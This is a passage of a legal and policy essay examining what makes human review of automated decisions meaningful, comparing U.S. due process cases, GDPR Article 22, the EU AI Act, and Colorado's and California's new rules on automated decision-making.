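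As a statement of the law, the inequality leaves out a lot. The Court did no such arithmetic, and it gave "substantial weight" to administrators' good-faith judgment that their procedures were fair, which the formula omits. The formula also leaves out the opposite error, paying someone ineligible, which a hearing might make more or less common. It treats 5,000 lost by a family with no savings as equal to 5,000 saved by an agency, unless *H* is adjusted to reflect what the loss does to the family. And it gives no value to being heard apart from its effect on accuracy, though being heard is what Pasquale most wants to protect.

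It also omits a minimum that the Court did not subject to cost-weighing. According to *Mathews*, the essence of due process is that a person facing serious loss has notice of the case against him and an opportunity to meet it. Citron credits Friendly with emphasizing a similar core: an unbiased tribunal, clear notice of the grounds for the agency's action, and a chance to say why the agency should not act. These are among the cheaper parts of a hearing. A review falls below this minimum if the reviewer is not allowed to read anything the claimant sends.

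### When no relevant fact is in dispute

Sometimes a hearing cannot reduce the probability of error because nothing remains to be established. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Dixon v. Love* (1977) concerned an Illinois law that let a state official suspend or revoke a driver's licence without a prior hearing if the official's records, or other sufficient evidence, showed that the driver fell into one of 18 categories. One category covered drivers whose repeated traffic convictions showed a lack of reasonable care or a disrespect for the law. The driver could have a full administrative hearing only after losing the licence. The Court upheld this arrangement and said, as in *Mathews*, that the only question was the timing of the hearing.

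The process closely resembles a simple automated decision that takes a list of convictions and produces a suspension. A U.S. Supreme Court justice later explained in a separate opinion that so little procedure was enough at the first stage because the driver had already had the opportunity for a full judicial hearing on each conviction. The official could rely on the record because courts had found the facts in it.

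An agency can use *Dixon* to justify a summary decision only if the facts on file come from a proceeding in which the person could contest the evidence, as a conviction does. An average of 1,000 a fortnight and a fraud score both fail that test. Even a list of convictions can contain one that belongs to another driver with the same name, which is one reason the later hearing matters.

In *Connecticut Department of Public Safety v. Doe* (2003), the U.S. Supreme Court went further and required no hearing at any time. Connecticut published a register of people convicted of sexual offences. A man on the register, suing as John Doe, said he was not currently dangerous and that the state owed him a hearing to prove it. The Court held that the law made registration depend on the conviction alone. Even if Doe had proved he was not dangerous, he would have stayed on the register. In the inequality,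 *p* − *q* was zero, so no hearing could be worth its cost.

The logic is sound, but it gives whoever writes the rule a great deal of power. If a statute grants a benefit to people who are unable to work, a claimant's ability to work is relevant, and she can ask for a chance to prove that she cannot. If the statute instead grants the benefit to people whom a program scores above 70, the only relevant fact is her score. A reviewer who confirms that she scored 68 has done everything that *Doe* could require. She would have to challenge the rule itself, and weighing the costs of procedure does not help her do that. The Court in *Doe* left open whether the register was unconstitutional for reasons unrelated to procedure.

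### Matching review to risk

Recent supporters of this view mostly worry that governments will demand too much procedure for harmless software. In *The Spectrum of AI Integration*, Martin, Surani and colleagues (2024) object to rules that require the same set of safeguards whenever a public body uses AI. They criticize a 2023 draft memo from the White House's Office of Management and Budget, which applied a list of minimum practices, including an option to opt out where practicable, to any system that would "meaningfully influence" decisions about benefits. The final version of March 2024 narrowed the scope but still divided systems into those that affected rights and those that did not. Martin and colleagues read *Mathews* to mean that procedure should increase with risk, rather than all applying once a system crosses a single threshold.

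They illustrate this with unemployment insurance. At one end of their spectrum, software turns scanned forms into readable text. Further along, it summarizes documents, flags claims as possible fraud or drafts a preliminary decision for an official. At the far end, it decides the claim alone. Michigan used a system near that end that falsely accused thousands of people of fraud. Some of them reported fines as high as $100,000. A right to human review makes sense for such a system. But if claimants could opt out of software that checks whether a form is blank, the agency might have to run two processes side by side, which would make everyone wait longer.

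The wait matters because human administration is often already poor. Martin and colleagues report that states paid 97 percent of unemployment claims on time before the COVID-19 pandemic, but less than 60 percent when applications surged. In 2022, nearly half of the denials in SNAP, the US food assistance program, were wrong or lacked proper notice. *C* therefore includes both the money an agency spends and the harm to other claimants when extra procedure delays their cases.

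Their spectrum is a reasonable guide, but a tool is hard to place on it without knowing what the official sees. Martin and colleagues put software that summarizes and translates documents near the harmless end. If that software omits one sentence from a doctor's letter, and the official has no time to read the original, the summary determines the outcome, much as the form with no place for an amputation did. The letter would still be in the file, but nothing would prompt the official to open it. Martin and colleagues do recommend evaluating software and officials together to guard against automation bias, and such an evaluation could reveal the problem if it compared the summaries with the originals.

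Coglianese and Lai (2022), in *Assessing Automated Administration*, propose that the justification an agency needs depends on what is at stake and on how far the software displaces human judgment. Software may supply one input to a human decision, set a default that stands unless a person overrides it, or make the final decision. A chatbot that resets office passwords can work alone without much controversy. A system that sets defaults in high-stakes cases needs careful testing and often public consultation. Coglianese and Lai intend this partly as practical advice on avoiding lawsuits and political trouble, which differs somewhat from explaining what a claimant is owed.

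They also apply *Mathews* directly, and conclude that automated decisions would "likely pass muster quite easily" if they reduced errors and cost less. They insist on comparing software with the officials it would replace, who tire, hold biases and disagree with one another. This comparison is fair when an agency is choosing between software and officials, but it doesn't settle whether the software needs a further safeguard. Suppose a program lowers the error rate from 10 percent to 5 percent. Telephoning each claimant would cost 20 per call and catch one in five of the remaining errors. If each error does 5,000 of harm, a call prevents 0.01 × 5,000 = 50 of expected harm. That is more than the call costs, so the agency should make it, even though the program already makes half as many errors as the officials did.

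### One fault and many claimants

Citron argues that courts will miscalculate when they apply *Mathews* to software. Full hearings, like those the Court refused the pupils in *Goss*, cost money in every new case. Having an expert examine a program is also expensive, but once the expert has found a fault and a programmer has corrected it, every later claimant benefits at almost no further cost. A court that considers only the claimant before it will count the whole expense of the examination but very little of its benefit.

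A hypothetical example shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose having an expert examine the code would cost 150,000, and a claimant has lost 5,000. Even if the expert were certain to find the fault, the examination would cost 30 times as much as it saved, and a court would refuse it. But if the same fault wrongly cut off 400 people, they lost 400 × 5,000 = 2,000,000, more than 13 times the cost. If the expert were certain to find the fault, the examination would be worthwhile with only 31 people affected. With 400 affected, it would be worthwhile even if the expert had only a one in ten chance of finding anything, since 0.1 × 2,000,000 = 200,000.

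Citron's objection is less damaging to the idea of weighing costs than it may seem. In *Mathews* itself, the Supreme Court told courts to consider the generality of cases, and Citron would recalibrate the test to cover all the decisions a program will make. In practice, though, a judge with one claimant in court cannot know about the other 399, and the agency may not know about them either. Citron points out that officials tend to investigate only one kind of mistake. If a terrorist got past the software behind the US "No Fly" list, they might well study and repair it, but they probably would not if it flagged a four-year-old child. An agency that looks for errors this way will underestimate *p* for innocent people.

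One reply is that the law already has ways to pool such costs. In a class action, one person sues on behalf of everyone in the same position, so the court can weigh the cost of an expert against their combined losses. In *Mackey v. Montrym* (1979), a driver brought a class action against a Massachusetts law under which his licence had been suspended without a prior hearing. He won in the trial court but lost in the U.S. Supreme Court, which cited *Dixon*. Pooling makes it more likely that a court will count the benefits properly, but the claimants can still lose. They also have to discover that they share a problem, which is difficult when each has received only a vague letter.

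An audit can spread the cost of review across many cases without a lawsuit. Martin and colleagues suggest that agencies regularly have people check a random sample of the software's outputs. If 400 of 40,000 decisions are wrong, a sample of 300 has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one error. At 100 per case, the sample would cost 30,000, a fifth of the price of examining the code.

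But the people who check the sample must be able to recognize an error. Auditors who recalculated 300 averaged debts from the annual totals would find every calculation correct. To discover the fault, they would have to obtain payslips. Auditing therefore still requires somebody to find facts, but only for a sample of cases. Without a sample checked this way, nobody has a sound estimate of *p*, so an agency that claims extra procedure is not worth the cost is guessing.

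### Reweighing old procedures

If the right procedure depends on costs and risks, it should change when they do. In *Adaptable Due Process*, Parkin (2012) argues that American courts have neglected this implication of *Mathews*. The U.S. Supreme Court had never decided whether a procedure it once approved could become unconstitutional when circumstances changed, and hearings for benefit claimants looked almost the same as they had in the 1970s.

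His main example is about frozen bank accounts in New York. In 1983 Cynthia McCahey found that a creditor had frozen her account, although it held only welfare payments, which state law protected from creditors. It took her four and a half months to get the money back. A federal appeals court applied *Mathews* and decided in 1985 that the state did not have to protect her before the freeze, since a warning might allow debtors to hide their assets. By 2000, the government was paying benefits electronically, with a tag that identified them. Bernie Huggins, whose disability benefits a creditor had frozen, argued that a bank could now easily check for protected money before freezing an account. The trial judge acknowledged that Huggins had raised valid concerns but considered himself bound by the 1985 decision.

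Another judge in the same courthouse heard nearly the same argument from Dennis Mayers and reweighed the factors. He found that the cost of the check had become "negligible" relative to its benefit and let the case proceed. New York changed its law in 2008, before the case was over. Parkin was one of Mayers's lawyers, so he is not a neutral observer, but the example is strong because the harm to the account holder stayed much the same while *C* fell almost to nothing.

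Technology can also raise the probability of error. Parkin describes a practice called "autoposting" at New York City's welfare agency, where a recipient who deliberately missed a single appointment could temporarily lose benefits. The agency's computer recorded every recipient as having deliberately missed every appointment unless a caseworker entered a note that the recipient had attended. When caseworkers forgot to do this, the resulting errors always counted against the recipient.

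Reweighing would not always favour claimants. An agency could argue that better data have made some hearings unnecessary, and a court that took Parkin's approach seriously would have to consider that argument. He also acknowledges that courts have had little guidance on when to depart from an earlier decision. But the balance is not difficult for autoposting. The computer makes the same entry whether the recipient stayed at home or the caseworker forgot to type a note, so a reviewer who has only that entry cannot tell which happened. A telephone call to the caseworker might settle it, at very little cost compared with the loss of someone's benefits.

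## The view that authority and competence make review meaningful

Many regulators regard a review as meaningful if the reviewer has the authority to overturn the machine's decision and knows enough to see when it is wrong, whether or not there is a hearing. Authority matters because a reviewer who telephones a caseworker and learns that the computer's entry is wrong still needs permission to change it. This view developed in European data protection law, and newer laws elsewhere have adopted much of it. It has a practical advantage over the due process cases because it also applies to private lenders, employers and online platforms.

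### The European standard

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organization may still make such a decision if a contract with the person makes it necessary, legislation authorizes it, or the person has explicitly consented. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision.

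Article 22 does not apply if a person takes part in the original decision, because software has not made it alone. Otherwise, the affected person can often ask for human intervention afterwards. Organizations are tempted to avoid Article 22 by having somebody click "approve" and then claiming that a human made the decision.

The Article 29 Working Party, a body of national regulators that the European Data Protection Board has since replaced, wrote in its *Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making and Profiling* (2018) that human oversight must be more than a token gesture. An employee who routinely applies the software's results without influencing them does not count as human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

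Each condition deals with a different failure. A clerk may see that a score is absurd but not be allowed to depart from it, while a manager may be allowed to but not know what the score measures. Someone with both authority and understanding may still read only the score, even when the rest of the file contradicts it. A company that prevents all three failures has done much more than have someone sign off on the automated decision.

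The standard is less helpful when the file is incomplete. Suppose a woman had no income from January to June and then started a steady job at 4,000 a month. Her tax record shows 24,000 for the year. A lender's software divides this by 12, credits her with 2,000 a month, and recommends refusing a loan that requires an income of 3,000 a month. A loan officer reads the whole file, which contains the annual total, the formula and the recommendation. He has considered all the relevant data the lender holds, and he may still refuse her. The guidelines do not specify whether "all the relevant data" includes data the lender never collected.

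They set a higher standard for review after a complaint, when the reviewer should make a thorough assessment that includes any additional information the person provides. If the applicant sends her payslips, the reviewer has to consider them, although he has no duty to ask for them. But if the loan officer's involvement in the original decision was meaningful by the weaker standard, Article 22 does not apply, and she has no right under it to this more thorough review.

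### Two rulings on who really decided

In the SCHUFA case (*OQ v Land Hessen*, 2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union had to decide which company makes the decision when one calculates a score and another acts on it. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that estimates how likely people are to make their payments. A woman known as OQ could not get a loan after SCHUFA gave the lender information about her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the details as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

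The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the recipient "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The Court reasoned that there would otherwise be a gap in legal protection, because the agency would owe people nothing under Article 22 and the bank could not explain a score without knowing how it was calculated.

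Under this ruling, a bank employee who nearly always follows a score does not make it a human decision. The Court did not say how much independent work by the employee would be enough, because the dispute was about the agency. Banks could respond by giving loan officers real discretion, or by adding a few more figures to the same screen and calling the result a broader assessment.

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on claims by drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud, which in some cases meant using software to manipulate the driver app. Uber said that its risk team had investigated, and a lower court had accepted this in 2021. But the appeal court found that Uber had failed to show that its employees' part was much more than symbolic. The court lacked information about the employees' qualifications and knowledge, and it noted that nobody at Uber had discussed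 the allegations with the drivers in person.

The remark about conversations brings the European standard somewhat closer to requiring a hearing. An analyst may fully understand how Uber's software detects manipulation and still not know that a driver had lent somebody his phone. The court treated the lack of contact as one sign that the human role was limited, but it did not hold that every reviewer must speak to the person affected. It also expected Uber to prove what its employees had done, which is sensible because a driver has no way of knowing.

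### Newer rules in Europe and Britain

The United Kingdom replaced its version of Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the new Article 22A, in force since February 2026, a decision counts as made by software alone if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision depends on profiling. The Article does not mention authority, competence or evidence, but ministers may specify in regulations what counts as meaningful. British law now permits automated decisions more widely than before, except for some that use sensitive data such as health records, but Article 22C requires safeguards. These include a chance to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. A person can therefore put new facts to the reviewer, but the Article does not specify what the reviewer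 must do with them.

Regulators in continental Europe have concentrated on reviewers' working conditions. In 2025 the Dutch Data Protection Authority consulted on practical guidance about meaningful human intervention, covering the people involved, the technology, the process and the way an organization manages them. It said that time pressure and confusing screens can affect what a reviewer decides. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, published a paper on human oversight in September 2025. It warned that a nominal overseer can create a false sense of security and end up taking the blame for a badly designed system. In both documents, authority is something an employee may have on paper but be unable to exercise when there are too many cases and too little time.

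Once the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems apply, Article 14 will require suppliers to build these systems so that a person can understand their capacities and limits, remain alert to automation bias, interpret the output, and disregard or reverse it. Article 26 will require organizations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

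This competence mostly concerns the software. A well-trained loan officer would know that dividing an annual income by 12 misleads when someone has recently started work, but he would not know whether a particular applicant had, and Article 14 gives him no power to find out. The Act requires more for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. With some exceptions for policing and border control, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. They have to check a fact about a particular person, though possibly from the same images.

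In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 to state when organizations may use fully automated decisions, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. The new text would also clarify that such a decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. The proposal was still pending in February 2026, when the EU's data protection authorities gave their opinion on it, and it will take effect only if the European Parliament and the Council adopt it. It would keep the rights to human intervention and to contest a decision, so it would not settle what a reviewer must do.

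### Colorado's requirement of primary evidence

Colorado has come closest to requiring reviewers to examine the basis for the software's output. Its *Senate Bill 26-189* became law in May 2026 and applies to decisions from 1 January 2027. It covers software that materially influences important decisions in fields such as employment, housing, lending and education. People can ask the business for "meaningful human review" of a decision that goes against them.

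Under the Act's definition of this phrase, the reviewer must have authority to approve, modify or override the decision, must be trained to conduct the review, and must not default to the software's output. The business must also give the reviewer enough information to understand the output's purpose, its limitations, the kinds of data behind it and the main factors that produced it. These requirements resemble the European standard, but the Act adds that the reviewer must consider "relevant, available primary evidence".

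The Act does not define primary evidence. In the loan example, it would naturally mean payslips or bank statements, not a calculated monthly income. If the lender already has the applicant's statements, the reviewer must look at them. The reviewer should also have to look at any payslips she encloses with her request. That check would have been enough to correct the refusal.

Whether Colorado requires fact-finding in the full sense depends on the meaning of "available". If only the employer has the payslips, they may count as available because the lender could get them by sending an email, or as unavailable because the lender doesn't have them. The Act doesn't specify which reading applies. If "available" covers only what the lender already has, a lender that collects fewer documents leaves its reviewer with less to consider, which would reward it for keeping a poor file. If it also covers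 what the lender could easily get, the reviewer has to do some investigating.

The Act also lets people correct inaccurate personal data, but not opinions, predictions or scores. The applicant's annual income of 24,000 is accurate, so she has nothing to correct. The lender could say that the 2,000 a month is an estimate and therefore exempt. She would need the human review, because the false premise lies between a correct input and an output she has no right to correct.

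### When a decision-maker has seen a score

Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026), a law firm commentary, stresses that Colorado's AI Act contains no general exception for human review. If it exempted any decision where a human had glanced at the score, businesses could avoid the Act. Coverage depends on whether the system's output was more than a trivial factor and affected the outcome. This is hard for an outsider to establish because it depends on what a manager was thinking.

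The state's Department of Law addressed this problem in rules it adopted on 19 November 2026. Staney (2026) quotes the relevant text in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a newsletter for recruiters. If software produces a rank, score, classification or recommendation about a person, and the business reviews that output before or during the decision, the rules presume that the output materially influenced the decision. The business can rebut the presumption only by producing evidence.

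The rules list the kinds of evidence that help:

- The decision-maker independently analysed substantial information other than the software's output.
- The decision-maker had the time reasonably necessary to do so.
- The decision-maker had the authority to conduct a separate review.
- The decision-maker had expertise in the subject.
- The business reached a decision that was inconsistent with the output.

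In one example in the rules, a hiring manager examines work samples, interviews every candidate and sees their scores. The presumption applies because the manager saw the scores, but the employer can probably rebut it by documenting the interviews and work samples. An employer cannot rebut it if the manager simply hires the person at the top of the list. Staney, who has spent 20 years in the industry, writes that employers have tracked how fast recruiters work but never how they decide. Many employers would therefore have trouble producing the evidence even if their recruiters had interviewed the candidates and examined their work.

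A score can also shape a decision by determining what the manager sees. Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado's New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026) describes an employer that ranks several hundred applicants and mainly interviews those with the highest scores. The manager may have complete independence and plenty of time to question these people, but that does not help the applicant in 200th place, about whom he has gathered no evidence. The rules sensibly treat filtering information as a possible form of material influence.

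In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that the presumption in the October draft of these rules went beyond the statute. The objection has some merit, because a person can see a score without using it. But the Act expressly allows the attorney general to adopt presumptions on this point, and the employer is much better placed than an applicant to show what its manager did.

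The presumption settles only whether the Act covers a decision. An employer that rebuts it has not shown that the decision was right, or that the manager conducted a "meaningful human review" in the Act's sense. To rebut it, an employer can point to independent analysis of "substantial information, other than the ADMT output" (ADMT is the Act's abbreviation for the software), but to provide a meaningful review, it must have someone consider primary evidence. A written summary from another vendor is information other than the output, but it is not primary evidence. According to Mondaq's *Colorado's Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026), the October draft referred to primary evidence in the test for rebuttal too. As Staney quotes them, the adopted rules set a weaker test.

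### Asking a Colorado business for a review

After a refusal, the business has 30 days to tell the person what part the software played. If she asks for a human review, the business must confirm her request within 10 days and complete the review within 45. Even if she asks on the day the notice arrives, she could wait until 75 days after the refusal for an answer. That may be acceptable for a loan, but by then somebody else will usually have rented the flat or started the job.

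Staney also quotes a provision that AI "may not assist" in the review. This bars a company from using one program to check another's recommendation. The reviewer still sees the original recommendation and must understand it to review it, so automation bias remains possible. Mondaq reports that the October draft made an exception for tools that only summarize, organize or translate information. A reviewer who relied on a summary of the applicant's bank statements might never see that her salary began in July.

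Independence receives less attention in the Act. The business chooses the reviewer, and the definition does not stop it from choosing the person who made the original decision. *Goldberg* would not allow a welfare agency to do that. According to Mondaq, the October draft added some protection by barring businesses from steering reviewers or retaliating against them. An outside reviewer could qualify if the contract kept the business from influencing individual decisions. The draft also required reviewers to consider the person's individual circumstances and to understand the subject.

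A larger limitation is that businesses must provide a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The October draft listed factors for judging this, including the size of the harm, whether it is reversible, the value of the available primary evidence, the marginal cost of the review, technical feasibility, the company's capacity and the supply of qualified reviewers. A review would be presumed reasonable if the decision caused a severe and irreversible denial of a basic need such as food or shelter, unless the business showed that a review was impossible or could not change the outcome.

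The list is close to the *Mathews* test, using the value of the evidence as a proxy for how much a review could reduce error. Like *Connecticut Department of Public Safety v. Doe*, it makes a review unnecessary when no fact could change the result. But a court weighed the factors in those cases, while here the company weighs them first, including its own expense. The National Law Review (2026) reports that under the adopted rules, a company that refuses a review must support its refusal with specific evidence. This requirement is useful, but an applicant who disagrees cannot sue under the Act because only the attorney general can enforce it.

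There is also little evidence so far on the rules' costs and benefits. Crenshaw complained that the Department had published no quantitative analysis of what the rules would cost businesses, and no one has estimated how many wrong decisions the reviews would correct.

### Who is exempt, and the order on enforcement

The Act covers public benefits and essential government services, including decisions on eligibility and renewal, but its duties fall on a "person doing business in Colorado". The Department stated in a letter with its October draft that the Act does not apply to state and local governments, though according to Mondaq it encouraged them to comply voluntarily. On that reading, the Act would not protect someone whose benefits agency averages her income. A private contractor that itself decides who gets a service might be covered, but if it only runs the software and the agency decides,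 the duties would fall on the agency, which is exempt.

The Due Process Clauses bind government but not most companies. Colorado's requirement of primary evidence applies only to companies, so a claimant whose benefit debt was calculated by averaging would have to rely on the Constitution and the program's own statutes.

Several private decisions also fall outside the Act. It treats insurers subject to a separate Colorado law on algorithms as compliant in their insurance business, and it exempts most health-care bodies covered by federal privacy law, except as employers. Other states have passed laws specifically about insurance denials. The Act also excludes activities relating to fraud-prevention technology, so it might not cover a driver in the position of Uber's drivers if he was accused of fraud.

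Nobody can yet enforce the Act against the businesses it does cover. The AI company xAI has challenged it in federal court. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) explains that an order in that case, *xAI v. Weiser*, bars the attorney general from enforcing the Act until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's motion to block it. xAI has 28 days from the adoption of the rules to file that motion, or until 17 December 2026 if counted from 19 November, but it may decide not to file. The order does not postpone the Act's effective date of 1 January.

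Even after that, enforcement may be lenient. Until 2030, the attorney general must generally give a business 60 days to correct a violation before taking action, unless the violation is knowing or repeated. Crenshaw quotes the Department's statement that it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", which probably would not include a reviewer's good-faith failure to open the payslips.

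### California's test

California's rules on automated decision-making technology take effect on the same day as Colorado's law but treat human involvement differently (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). California regulates software only if it replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning the business uses the output to make a significant decision without human involvement. A business can therefore avoid the rules by putting a suitable person in charge of the decision.

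The reviewer must understand what the output means and how to use it, must weigh it alongside whatever else bears on the case, and must have the authority to settle the outcome, or alter it, in light of what that shows. This standard is nearly the same as the European one and has the same weakness. In the loan example, a loan officer can understand the recommendation, read everything in the file and have full authority, but still lack the only documents that matter.

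When the rules apply, the business must either let people opt out of the automated process or let them appeal to a human reviewer with authority to overturn the decision. There are exceptions, including for some software that only assesses how well an applicant would perform in a job. People who appeal can submit information for the reviewer to consider. So, as under the GDPR, a person refused outright by software may have a better chance to present new facts than a person whose case a human looked at briefly at the start.

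The two states' rules also cover different organizations. California's apply only to businesses that meet certain thresholds, such as annual revenue of about $28 million or handling the personal information of 100,000 consumers or households. Colorado's have no such threshold and include nonprofits. A small landlord who relies on a tenant score could be subject to Colorado's rules but would usually be exempt from California's.

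### Comparing the tests

The table shows what each test requires of the reviewer. "Not stated" means that the legislation or guidance leaves the matter open, so an organization may provide the safeguard but does not have to.

| Test | Authority | Competence | Time | Independence | Access to evidence | Power to gather more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR guidelines, original decision | To change the decision | Required | Not stated | Not stated | All relevant data | Not stated |
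| GDPR guidelines, after a complaint | To change the decision | Required | Not stated | Not stated | All relevant data and anything the person adds | Not stated |
| UK Articles 22A and 22C | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | The person may make representations | Not stated |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | To disregard or reverse the output | In overseeing the system | Not stated, though support is required | Not stated | Information about the system | Not stated |
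| Colorado, to rebut the presumption | To conduct a separate review | Expertise in the subject | Time reasonably necessary | Independent analysis | Substantial information besides the output | Not stated |
| Colorado Act, review on request | To approve, modify or override | Training in the review | Not stated | Not stated | Relevant, available primary evidence | Not stated, unless "available" implies it |
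| California, human involvement | To make or change the decision | In interpreting the output | Not stated | Not stated | The output and other relevant information | Not stated |

Nearly all the tests require authority, but none plainly obliges a reviewer to obtain a document that the organization does not have, or to question anyone. California's involvement test and the GDPR guidelines on original decisions require access to a file. Article 14 of the AI Act does not require even that, since an overseer could comply by understanding the system. The GDPR, the UK's Article 22C and California's appeal process let a person add evidence after a complaint, which is enough if she has the evidence and knows that it matters. Only Colorado's Act directs the reviewer to consider primary evidence, and it does not expressly require the reviewer to look for it.

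Supporters of the view can reasonably answer that a competent reviewer knows when a file is inadequate. If a loan depends on monthly income and the file gives only an annual total, a competent loan officer would see that the average proves little, and his authority to change the decision lets him act on that. On this account, fact-finding doesn't need a separate rule because it is part of being good at the job. The tests don't mention the power to gather evidence, but no organization has to read that omission as a prohibition.

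The view that authority and competence make review meaningful is more convincing for public bodies than for companies. If a benefits agency has the burden of proof, a reviewer who notices a gap in the evidence can cancel the debt. A lender has no such burden, so its loan officer may notice that the file does not establish what an applicant earns and refuse her for that reason. He has used his authority and competence and has not deferred to the software, but he has reached the same wrong result. To reach the right one, he has to ask for her payslips, and he may need a rule requiring him to do so if the company measures him by the number of files he closes.

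A test could easily require the reviewer to ask the person for evidence on any disputed fact that the file does not settle, and to make simple inquiries of others who have that evidence. This would demand much less than an oral hearing. In the loan example, the reviewer would only have to send an email. Colorado's Department of Law could arguably impose such a requirement by interpreting "available" to include documents that a business can obtain with reasonable effort.

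Such a rule would still depend on a notice that tells the applicant what to dispute. The August version of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* would have required a business to identify any inference among its main reasons for a decision, and the personal data behind it. The lender would have had to tell the applicant that it inferred a monthly income of 2,000 from her annual total. Mondaq reports that the October draft removed the separate duty to disclose the main reasons.

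## The view that safeguards belong on the system, not the single case

Some critics of human review want the main safeguards to apply to the system, because correcting one decision doesn't fix the software. If a loan applicant learns that the lender wrongly divided her annual income by 12, she can dispute the result, but the software will go on making the same error with other people's incomes. These critics want someone to test the system before use, monitor it afterwards and answer for the decision to adopt it. Some of them also think that reviewing single cases can do harm by making a bad system look safe.

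### What governments ask of human overseers

Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 documents, including laws, bills, official guidance and papers about American risk assessments in criminal justice and child welfare. He sorted them by the form of human oversight they prescribe. Twenty restrict decisions that software makes *alone*, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Fourteen require that officials keep their *discretion* to depart from the software's advice. Seven require *meaningful* human input. They do not define the term precisely, but together, much like the European standard, they require authority, competence and attention to all the relevant information.

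Green first argues that none of these forms reliably protects people. A rule about decisions that software makes alone does not cover many of the most disputed systems, such as risk scores for judges, because an official makes the final decision. The other two forms require more of officials, but Green cites experiments in which people were bad at judging when to depart from an algorithm's advice. He adds that overseeing an algorithm is harder than the original job. Agencies adopt algorithms because they predict better than staff, then ask the same staff to recognize the bad predictions.

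This last argument is weaker when the official knows something the algorithm does not. A caseworker may predict fraud less accurately than the algorithm but still be able to see from a payslip that a particular claimant told the truth.

His second criticism is that the promise of oversight makes people comfortable with algorithms that agencies should not be using. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider scores from COMPAS, a program that estimates a defendant's chance of being arrested again, at sentencing. The court had doubts about such programs, so it required a written warning with the score and did not allow the score to determine the sentence. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green sees a contradiction, because the score is useless if it never changes a sentence and has to be good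 enough to justify the change if it does. The court could answer that a score may affect the sentence in some cases without deciding any of them alone, but it would still have to show that the score was accurate enough to be used that way.

### Who takes the blame

Oversight policies also shift responsibility from leaders to lower-level staff. Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was plainly wrong. The police chief said that facial recognition had not failed and blamed "a horrible investigation". According to Green, the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. Green accepts that the officers could have investigated more thoroughly, but the department's leaders had chosen the system.

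*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) named this pattern. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a *moral crumple zone*, the person nearest the machine absorbs the blame for a failure she could barely control, which protects the technological system. One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. The operators shut off emergency pumps because they thought too much water was flowing, when the reactor was actually losing coolant. They had no direct reading of one crucial water level, so they inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. Newspapers reported a human error. Elish does not deny the error, but the designers had left out the reading, and the managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the trouble.

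A reviewer who sees only a score and a file is in much the same position as those operators. If she confirms a debt calculated from average earnings, her signature makes it look as if a person has checked what the claimant earned, and if the debt turns out to be false, the agency can blame her. Clyde (2021), in the opinion piece *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability*, similarly complains that social networks' content moderators carry responsibility for decisions but have no power over the process.

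Green suggests that operators should still be accountable, but less so if nobody could reasonably have done what the agency asked of them. By this standard, a caseworker is at fault if she ignored the payslips on her desk, but not if her agency forbade her to ask for them.

### Approval before use

Green proposes that an agency should have to justify an algorithm in writing before using it for high-stakes decisions. He would ban some uses outright, including facial recognition by the police. For the rest, the agency must determine who should decide by considering how much the decision depends on individual discretion and how trustworthy the algorithm is, given what is at stake.

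| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm's help where research shows a benefit | Only people |
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm's help where research shows a benefit |

If the agency wants people and software to work together, it must also show that the combination works. Unless it produces evidence that its reviewers can do the job, everyone should assume that they can't. Green would begin the testing with laboratory experiments on members of the public, who are quick to recruit, and then repeat them with practitioners. After adoption, the agency would keep monitoring, for example by checking overrides for racial disparities.

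The agency would then publish its report, and the public or an elected body would have to approve it. Green uses Cambridge, Massachusetts, as a local model, where city departments need the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

Such a process could have stopped income averaging. Calculating a benefit debt takes little discretion, so the question would have been whether the calculation was trustworthy. The agency could have answered it by checking a sample of averaged incomes against payslips. Experiments on reviewers would also have to include files with errors and measure whether the reviewers find them.

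### A right to a better machine

In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Huq goes further than Green and rejects a general right to human review. He considers a difficult case from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, could not get federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her, and the mistake came to light only when one conscientious person looked into it. Huq replies that a mistake does not by itself wrong anyone. Criminal courts convict some innocent people, and we tolerate a certain number of these errors. For Huq, the relevant question is whether the system that classified Taylor was flawed.

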